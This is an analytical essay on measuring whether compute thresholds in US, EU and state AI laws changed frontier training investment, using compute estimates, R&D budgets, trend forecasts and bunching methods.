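Suppose a developer planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but improved its algorithms by 30% to avoid the EU's duties and got the same model from 9.2 × 10^24. The test scores would be the same, so a compute estimate based on them would still be 1.2 × 10^25. The data would show no response to the threshold, even though the developer had cut its run by 23%.

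Ordinary progress in algorithms causes the same error, since it makes a recent model look as though it used more compute than it did. Epoch declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way for that reason. Epoch also leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which rely on extra inference. A study of thresholds has to separate falling compute from rising efficiency, so it can't use estimates that assume the efficiency trend. Without them, it would lose estimates for several of the best-known closed models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

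Epoch's latest list of this kind has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that Epoch believes fall below that level but can't rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025. Epoch grades nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, are above 10^26. Epoch separately lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. With GPT-4.5 included on the basis of its cluster figures, three or four models are above the American threshold, which is very few for a statistical test.

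Epoch compiled the list to find models above 10^25 operations, so it searched hardest among developers with enough hardware and among models with high scores. This makes the list less reliable just below the threshold, where a model scaled down to avoid it would be. The AI company Inflection reported that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies about 8.4 × 10^24 operations. Epoch entered the model at 1.0 × 10^25 because it outperforms an earlier Inflection model that used that much. That guess is reasonable for a general database, but it removes one of the few candidates for a model that a developer deliberately kept just below the threshold.

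### Dollars per final run

Converting compute to dollars requires two more uncertain numbers, utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch newsletter, use 15% to 35% for the utilisation of the initial run and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for a chip with about the H100's peak speed. With those ranges, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs from $120 million to $560 million. The extremes are unlikely, since both numbers would have to be at the ends of their ranges together. Even so, a 19% cut would be hard to detect in dollar estimates for single runs.

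Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, makes the conversion harder. The model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put utilisation in this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. An operation at 10% utilisation costs two and a half times as much as one at 25%, so as developers move work into this stage, a model right at a fixed threshold becomes more expensive even if chip prices stay the same.

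Epoch also derived some of its compute figures from costs. It estimated Mistral Large's training compute from the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing these models' costs by their compute to measure price-performance would only return the prices that Epoch had assumed.

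### A developer's total research compute

Final training runs take up a small part of research budgets. Press reports based on investor documents put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for that year's share of research compute costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the costs were spread over two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) compute to $5 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The figures probably exclude inference that Microsoft paid for in its own products.

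Of that $5 billion, about $500 million paid for the final runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu put the final runs' share at 9.6% and compare it with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. All three shares also depend on matching a year's spending to the models released about a quarter later.

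Given these shares, a threshold could change spending on final runs without changing total investment. If OpenAI had cut every final run in 2024 by 19%, the largest cut the model predicts when compliance costs 1% of a run, it would have freed about $90 million, or 1.8% of its R&D compute. OpenAI rented its chips from cloud companies and had plenty of experiments to run on them, so its total spending might not have changed. On average, the model predicts a cut of only 1.4% in flagship spending in the year a developer crosses the threshold, which is roughly 0.13% of an R&D budget divided like OpenAI's. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold per year. At that rate, it rises by 0.13% in about half a day.

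The size of final training runs and research budgets can also move in opposite directions for technical reasons. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Someone who looked only at the final runs would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about investment from someone who looked only at the budget.

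Anthropic has disclosed more recent figures than OpenAI. Its filing for a stock-market listing reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that expense went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You. Because spending in that quarter exceeded the total for the previous two, the half-year total can't isolate a rule's effect.

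In September 2026, Anthropic also released a breakdown of its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety research. Within the R&D that AI systems led, the share was about 12%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the 6% is conservative because it excludes safety classifiers and work that serves both safety and capability. 박정환's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), says outsiders could check the split by rerunning Anthropic's classification on a random sample of jobs.

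A study of thresholds needs compute for final training runs separated from compute for experiments, but the breakdown only separates safety research from everything else. It also covers just one week, which is too short because a large run might start or finish within it.

A fuller record is feasible. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to verify an agreed slowdown in AI research. Developers would log each job's chip-hours, owner, code and data, then publish total chip-hours by category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logs would be too easy to manipulate for this purpose, but argue that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Their main category, capabilities R&D, combines experiments with the training of new models, so a study of thresholds would need the developer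 to divide it further, which the underlying logs would make easy.

### Capital spending and chips

Large companies report their capital spending every quarter, and the accounting is reliable, but the totals cover more than frontier training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected 2026 AI capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion. Part of that pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. A training run of 10^26 operations costing $190 million is about 0.03% of the total.

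The capital spending behind a developer's training runs also tends to appear in another company's accounts. OpenAI owned very little computing hardware in 2024 and used Microsoft's data centres. If a rule had led OpenAI to plan smaller runs, Microsoft could have rented the spare capacity to someone else and kept building. Capital spending might still show whether legal certainty or the fear of stricter laws affected investment over several years, but only if the effect were far larger than the highest estimate of compliance costs.

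Epoch AI's figures for the stock of chips are less exact than company accounts but measure computing power more directly. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Much of it served other customers, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates what each developer uses separately from what it owns, though those estimates still combine research with inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic and xAI brings the share for 2025 to between 20% and 30%, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

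Chip stocks also grow too fast to reveal whether a developer has cut a training run to stay below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation it could complete 10^26 operations in about four days. A developer with access to a site like that has enough capacity for a run above the threshold, so the size of the site doesn't show whether the developer stopped just below it. Data on where companies build are more useful. Epoch tracks sites using satellite images and permits, so its data would eventually show a move from one country to another.

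### What each law counts

Even a perfect record of chip-hours wouldn't settle which side of a line a model is on, because the laws count different work.

| Rule | Initial run | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Generating synthetic data | Changes to an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whoever modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the change uses over a third of the original compute |
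| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Separate line for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Not specified | Same separate line |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Not specified | The developer's own changes add to the total |

The EU Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". Under its preamble, this covers activities meant to improve the model before release, including initial training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that another model writes). California's law doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating it comes before training and doesn't count.

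Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the released model, and allow exclusions only under clear criteria. They also warn that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Denain and Wu treat generating synthetic data as work done before the final training run, so Epoch's figure for a model can be lower than the total counted under EU law.

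An invented model shows how much this matters:

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial run | 8.7 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.7 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.6 × 10^25 | 10.3 × 10^25 |

If California's law leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, the total is 9.7 × 10^25, just below the state's threshold of 10^26. The EU's way of counting puts the same model just above 10^26, at 1.03 × 10^26, although the developer used the same chips for the same number of hours. The developer could also lower its Californian total without spending less by shrinking the initial run slightly and generating more synthetic data to compensate. A researcher who records each stage separately can recompute the total under any of the rules. Relabelling would then appear as a fall in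 the counted stages with no fall in chip-hours.

Under the EU's one-third rule, from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the invented model, that threshold would be about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, over three times the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Two companies could therefore do identical work and have different legal duties, depending on what the original developer had disclosed.

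## Forecasting investment without the rule

A forecast without the rule starts with how fast developers were already raising their training budgets. In this section, training investment means the cost of the largest final training run unless otherwise stated. Developers don't publish that cost each year, so forecasters infer its growth from training compute and how much computing a dollar buys.

### The growth identity

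A developer that rents chips gets an amount of training compute equal to its spending, times the operations a dollar buys at full speed, times utilisation. When quantities multiply, so do their growth rates:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in utilisation

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, so the estimates nearly agree even if utilisation hasn't changed.

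The forecast is still imprecise. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold for annual growth in training compute and 1.36- to 1.66-fold for performance per dollar. At the extremes, spending could be growing between 2.4-fold and 4.4-fold a year, so a run that costs $190 million today would have a successor in two years costing between $1.1 billion and $3.7 billion. Using older data, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found slower growth in costs, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the true rate is now 3.5-fold, a researcher who relied on that longer history would find spending at about twice the forecast after two years and might attribute the difference to a rule.

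If investment means the price of the chips themselves, the identity also needs a term for the length of the training run, because a developer that owns a cluster gets more compute from it by running it longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Spending on the cluster therefore grew 5 ÷ (1.49 × 1.4) = 2.4-fold a year, compared with about 3.4-fold for the rental cost of a run. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines similar figures, 2.5-fold for hardware investment and 1.5-fold for chips, to get roughly fourfold growth in compute.

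Training runs can't keep getting longer, because past a certain length a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster. After one year, compute would be 29% below a forecast that assumed the old rate, possibly in the year New York's law takes effect.

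Price-performance has also grown unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it rose by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips took over the market. For compute to grow fivefold a year, spending had to grow 4.7-fold a year in the earlier period but only 2.5-fold in the later one. A researcher who assumed the earlier rate would continue would therefore have found spending 47% below the forecast after one year of Blackwell, even if no rule had affected it. These figures use purchase prices, and rental prices can move differently, as the recent rise in the B200's rental price showed.

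Utilisation falls as developers move work into reinforcement learning. If a developer moves a fifth of its operations from a stage that runs at 25% utilisation to one that runs at 10%, it needs 30% more chip-hours for the same total compute, and so spends 30% more.

The supply of chips limits how fast developers can expand their computing. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing three- to fourfold a year, while new computing capacity worldwide has grown only about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can keep growing faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production enough to keep up would take dramatic economic changes. Growth in developers' compute will therefore probably slow at some point, regardless of legislation.

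### Better algorithms can raise or lower spending

The identity has no term for algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency affects how much compute a developer wants to buy. It can raise or lower that amount, depending on the developer's goal.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that a training run with compute C performs as well as a run with compute A × C would have with the old algorithms. A company that needs a set capability, such as a model good enough to answer customers' questions, needs a fixed value of A × C. If A doubles, the company needs half the compute and spends half as much.

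A company that gains from every improvement in capability faces a different choice. In the earlier model of a developer's decision, a run was worth aC^b and cost pC. With efficiency included, the net value is

a(AC)^b − pC

The developer adds compute until the next operation is worth what it costs, which gives

C = (ab/p)^(1/(1 − b)) × A^(b/(1 − b))

and multiplying by the price p gives the amount it spends:

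spending = (ab)^(1/(1 − b)) × (A/p)^(b/(1 − b))

With b = 0.5, the exponent on A/p is 1, so doubling efficiency doubles spending. With b = 0.2, it raises spending by 19%, and with b = 0.8, it multiplies spending by 16. Since A and p appear only as a ratio, halving the price of an operation has the same effect on spending as doubling efficiency.

Frontier developers are probably closer to this second case. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. A developer that aimed for the same capability every year would soon be selling something very cheap. But the same evidence suggests the model above overstates the rise in spending. When better algorithms spread to rivals, a given capability earns less, so a falls as A rises.

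As algorithms improve, a company with a fixed capability target would need less compute each year and fall further below a compute threshold, while a company that profits from more capability would use more compute and rise further above it. A rule might then appear to hold back small developers and spare large ones when both were only responding to more efficient algorithms.

### How fast efficiency grows

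To measure past algorithmic progress, most researchers start with Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that better algorithms made initial training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. The components they tested, together with the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, made training only 7.9 times more efficient.

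They then trained both types at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Their largest models had about 29 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating far beyond the sizes they tested.

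If much of the efficiency gain appears only in large training runs, efficiency depends partly on spending. A rule that made developers train smaller models would also slow the measured growth of efficiency. A researcher who adjusted for efficiency when comparing spending before and after the rule would therefore remove some of the rule's effect on spending from the estimate.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the estimated gain from better algorithms depends on the scale at which it is measured. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the newer algorithms give about a threefold gain. But if the company tried its 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, the 2025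 algorithms might need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. A forecast of investment without the rule needs the gain at the scale developers would have chosen without it, which nobody observes.

Other recent estimates vary much more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models that combined published designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead infers efficiency from the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability.

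| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as MIRI summarises them | 2012–2023 | Efficiency of initial training | About 3-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Efficiency of small initial runs, from data and design together | 1.9-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Models with known task lengths and compute | Efficiency including later training stages | 3.5-fold (95% interval 1.9 to 37) |
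| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Compute needed to catch up with an earlier capability, including later stages | 16- to 60-fold |

With b = 0.5 and chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the lowest rate implies that spending should grow 2.8-fold a year, and the highest implies 89-fold. Training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. The highest rates describe companies catching up with existing models, and they are poor estimates of what a frontier developer gains on its next run. But even the more modest range of two- to sixfold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is too wide to determine what developers would have spent without the rule.

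### Looking for a break in the trend

The usual way to test a rule with data from a single group over time is an interrupted time series. A researcher fits a trend to the period before the rule, extends it past the rule's date and measures how far the later data depart from it. For spending that grows exponentially, the equation is

ln(spending) = α + β × time + γ × after + δ × time since the rule

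where "after" is 0 before the rule and 1 from then on. The coefficient γ captures a sudden jump in spending and δ captures a change in its growth rate. If γ were −0.10, spending would have dropped by about 10% when the rule arrived.

The method works well when the old trend would clearly have continued, the rule took effect on a definite date, and nothing else changed around then. Hospitals that introduce a new hygiene rule can often meet these conditions, but frontier AI training meets none of them.

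Errors in estimating the trend can be as large as the rule's effect. If a researcher believes that training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year when the true rate was fourfold, actual compute will be 11% below the forecast after one year and 21% below after two, even if no developer responds to the rule. In the model of trimming, a developer whose compliance costs are 1% of a run would cut that run by at most 19%, and by 1.4% on average in the year it crosses the threshold. To detect a 1.4% cut after a year, the researcher would have to know that compute was growing between 4.93-fold and 5.07-fold a year, but Epoch AI's interval runs from 4 to 6.

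The error grows with the time between the last unaffected data and the rule. The 10^26 threshold became public in October 2023, and California's law applied from January 2026. Over those 26 months, mistaking fourfold annual growth for 4.5-fold produces a false gap of 23%, and mistaking it for fivefold produces a false gap of 38%.

Few models are large enough to use in estimating the trend. A hypothetical record might contain 30 frontier models spread evenly over three years, with the typical model a factor of two above or below the trend. A forecast of the trend two years after the record ends would then have a standard error of about 0.53 on the natural log scale. Even if the trend never changed, the forecast could easily miss it by a factor of 1.7 in either direction.

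According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. A researcher who treated 2023 as the last year free of the rules would have forecast another sixfold rise. Sales in the first year after the federal and European thresholds became public would then have come in 58% below that forecast. The end of the buying rush explains this gap much better than a reporting duty that applied to no known model at the time.

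### The break of February 2026

A recent dataset from OpenAI contains a trend break very close to the start date of a compute rule. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They show how well the company's models predict unseen text after their initial training, measured by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

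An interrupted time series with its break at 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect, would therefore suggest that the law made OpenAI's models improve much faster. No one has proposed this, and it's hard to see how publishing a safety framework could have that effect.

LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, though only as a baseline for judging other explanations. OpenAI, gw argues, failed to scale up initial training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing capacity it already had. The break coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026 that OpenAI's president described as two years of research arriving at once. If gw is right, the slow years were the unusual ones, and extending their trend past 2026 would give a bad forecast.

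The slow years also followed the federal executive order of October 2023. Perplexity depends on both compute and algorithmic efficiency, so the data don't show how much OpenAI spent. Someone could still read the stall as a deterrent effect or the recovery as a benefit of legal clarity.

Anthropic's chief scientist published a similar curve for his own company on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. That stage counts toward both the state and the EU thresholds.

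### A calendar of other shocks

Almost every date when a compute rule could have affected developers is close to a larger event. The calendar below uses Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, in 2025 dollars.

| Period | What happened to the rules | What else happened | Likely effect on final-run spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2023 | Federal order issued; EU line becomes public | Quarterly spending on H100-type chips reaches $13.4 billion, from $1.8 billion at the start of the year | Up |
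| Sept 2024 | Detailed federal reporting rule proposed; SB 1047 vetoed | OpenAI introduces its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini | Down for the initial run, up for reinforcement learning |
| Jan 2025 | Federal order revoked | DeepSeek releases R1; OpenAI and partners announce Stargate; Blackwell chips overtake H100s in sales | Unclear |
| Aug 2025 | EU duties begin to apply | OpenAI releases GPT-5; the GB300, a newer Blackwell chip, becomes the best-selling chip that quarter | Unclear |
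| Jan–March 2026 | California's law takes effect | OpenAI's initial training starts improving faster | Up, if larger runs caused the improvement |

January 2025 is the hardest case. On 20 January, President Trump revoked the federal order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that, according to Epoch AI, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months using less training compute. The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. An increase in training budgets that spring could have come from the end of the federal rule, from Stargate, or from R1, if developers concluded that each operation was now worth more. R1 could also have led developers to cut their budgets, if they concluded that they needed fewer operations.

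The shift to reasoning models is hard to date. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index of AI capabilities became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. On METR's measure of task length, progress became 40% faster in October 2024. One of Epoch AI's four measures shows no acceleration. Epoch AI adds that, within the same few months, developers increased inference, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. To subtract this shock from the spending record, a researcher would have to choose a date and a size for it, and either choice could create or erase an apparent effect of a few per cent.

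GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, and the move toward reinforcement learning explains this better than the EU's law does. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties began to apply, so a chart of its flagship models shows a drop right at the legal date, which could look like evidence that the law reduced investment. But GPT-4.5 was already well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold gave OpenAI no reason to make its next model slightly smaller.

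There are about as many shocks as flagship models from any one developer. If a statistician adds a variable for each shock, the equation can fit the record perfectly without providing any evidence of the rule's effect.

### Forecasts made in advance

Researchers who publish their forecast before they know the outcome can avoid choosing a trend to suit the result. In spring 2025, two groups published such forecasts of how many models would exceed each threshold, though neither was trying to measure the effect of a rule.

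Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, began with the total compute used for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed projection of 3.4-fold and a historical rate of 6.3-fold. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148).

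Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from hardware investment, price-performance and run length, then estimated how many other models would come close. If trends continued, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off and only a few models stay near the frontier, gave about 10, and an aggressive scenario gave about 80. The projection includes only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's notability criteria, such as heavy use or record performance. It counts versions built on the same initial training run as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once.

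Kumar and Manning's forecast has a better starting point than Epoch AI's for estimating what would have happened without the rule, because they took the distribution of model sizes from data that end in 2023. They left out 2024 because the records were incomplete, but this also removed most of the period in which developers knew about the thresholds. Epoch AI used announced data-centre plans and forecasts that its staff made in March 2025, when the EU's threshold had been public for over a year. If the rules had already changed developers' plans, Epoch AI's forecast would include some of that change, and comparing the forecast with what happened would understate the rules' effect.

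Kumar and Manning warn that the rules might make releasing models above a threshold less attractive, which would make their forecast too high. In principle, the difference between the forecast and the outcome would then measure the rules' effect. But the upper end of the forecast's 90% interval is about three times the lower end, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

So far there is little data to compare the forecasts with. Kumar and Manning counted two public models above 10^26 in April 2025. Steady exponential growth from there to 81 would give about 11 at the end of 2026, compared with Epoch AI's 30. An outcome of 15 would therefore exceed one forecast and fall well short of the other. Epoch AI's list of large models includes three or four above 10^26, but it has no entries later than mid-2025, so it can't be used to tell which forecast was closer.

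In the more detailed projection behind Kumar and Manning's forecast, the world's stock of AI-relevant compute grows 2.25-fold a year. The computing power of new chips has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, so that part of the forecast looks sound. The projection also depends on the share of the stock used for AI rising by half each year, which chip sales can't confirm.

### What a shortfall would mean

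If the count of models above 10^26 is well below 30 in January, the most likely explanation is missing information. Developers disclose less than they used to, outsiders need months to estimate a new model's compute, and models used only internally never enter the count. Fewer companies might also be able to afford such runs, or developers might have moved compute into inference and experiments. A count above 30 would also be weak evidence that the rules had no effect, since investment could have grown faster than forecasters expected and still been lower than it would have been without the rules.

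xAI released Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, in July 2025, and Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known run. At fivefold growth a year, the frontier should have reached about 5 × 10^27 by now. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's November dashboard lists as larger than the New Carlisle site, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could finish a run of that size in about 96 days at 40% utilisation. We can't tell from public information whether someone has trained a model that large without disclosing its size or the trend has slowed. The cost of crossing 10^26 can't explain the gap, because a developer planning a run fifty times that size would lose far more by shrinking it below the threshold than it would save.

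Trimming could account for only a small part of a shortfall in the model count. Suppose developers had planned 30 models between 10^26 and 10^27, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If compliance costs 1% of what a run costs, developers would trim only the runs planned at up to 1.23 times the threshold. Those runs make up 9% of the range, or about three models, so the count would fall from 30 to 27. The average cut is about 10%, so developers would spend roughly $60 million less on the three runs combined, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 14 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

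## Testing for models held just below the line

If developers trim runs that they had planned at 1.1 or 1.2 times a threshold, unusually many models should end up just below it and unusually few just above. Researchers can look for this pattern among models trained at about the same time, with the same chips and prices, so they have less need to forecast how fast budgets would have grown. Economists call the pattern bunching and have mostly studied it in income tax. In this section, training investment means the compute cost of one training run.

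### Why comparing the two sides fails

Regression discontinuity is a better-known way to study a cutoff. Suppose a scholarship goes to students who score at least 60 on an exam. Students who score 59 and 60 are nearly alike, and luck largely decides who gets which score, so if their earnings later differ, the scholarship is probably the cause.

Developers choose how much compute to use, can count it as a run proceeds, and can stop at 99% of the threshold. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that regression discontinuity is invalid when people fully control which side of a line they are on, and that researchers then use bunching methods.

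In a hypothetical case, two developers each plan a run at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. The larger one already employs compliance staff, so crossing the threshold costs it little and it trains the model as planned. The smaller one trims its run to just below the line. A researcher who compared their research budgets would find that the covered developer spends far more, and might conclude that coverage raises investment. That conclusion would be wrong, because the covered developer spends more due to its size, which is also why it was willing to cross the threshold.

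Comparing the compute used by models just above and just below the line doesn't show whether the rule changed anyone's plans either, because models above the line used more by definition.

Researchers who use regression discontinuity usually check first whether cases pile up on one side of the cutoff, because this suggests that people chose which side to be on. The bunching estimator measures the size of that pile-up.

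### The bunching estimator

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for American taxpayers clustered at kinks, the incomes where the tax rate on the next dollar changes. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem extended the method to notches, where the total burden jumps, as it does at a compute threshold. They studied Pakistan, where each tax bracket applied its rate to a person's whole income, so earning slightly more could raise the tax on all of it.

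To apply the method to AI, a researcher would first sort models by compute into bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale. In the invented data below, each bin's upper edge is 1.23 times its lower edge, and every tenfold range of compute would contain about 300 models without the rule. T is the threshold.

| Compute, as a multiple of T | Smooth fit | Models found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
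| 0.54–0.66 | 27 | 25 | −2 |
| 0.66–0.81 | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| 0.81–1.00 | 27 | 50 | +23 |
| 1.00–1.23 | 27 | 4 | −23 |
| 1.23–1.51 | 27 | 29 | +2 |
| 1.51–1.86 | 27 | 26 | −1 |

The researcher then picks a window around the line where the rule may have changed the number of models, here the two middle bins. In early papers, researchers chose the window by looking at the graph, according to a World Bank blog post on the method, though there are now statistical ways to do it. The window should extend some way below the line, because a developer can't predict a run's compute exactly and may leave a margin.

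Next comes a smooth curve through the bins outside the window. Kleven and Waseem fit an equation of this form:

count in bin j = β₀ + β₁x_j + β₂x_j² + … + β_p x_j^p + (a separate term for each bin in the window) + error

Here x_j is the bin's position, which for compute would be the logarithm of compute. The separate terms fit the window's bins perfectly, so those bins don't influence the curve. Predicting without those terms gives the number of models that the window would have held without the rule. In the table, that number is 27 per bin.

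The excess is the number of models found in the lower part of the window minus the number predicted, which comes to 23. The gap above the line is also 23. If trimming is the only response, the two should match, apart from random variation. A gap much larger than the excess would suggest that developers had cancelled runs or moved them further from the line.

Finally, the excess has to become a response. If planned runs were spread evenly through the window, then

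excess = models per tenfold range × log₁₀(end of the trimming band ÷ T)

If the excess is 23 and the density is 300, the base-10 logarithm is 23/300, or 0.077, so the band ends at about 1.19 times T. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, with b = 0.5, that implies a compliance cost of about 0.7% of the cost of a run.

That figure is an average over developers that responded and developers that didn't. Four models remain between T and 1.23T, perhaps because their developers had started training before the rule was clear or had already paid for the chips. If that explains all four, multiplying the excess by 27/23 gives 27 models and a band ending at 1.23T. Without those constraints, developers would have kept models planned within that band below the line.

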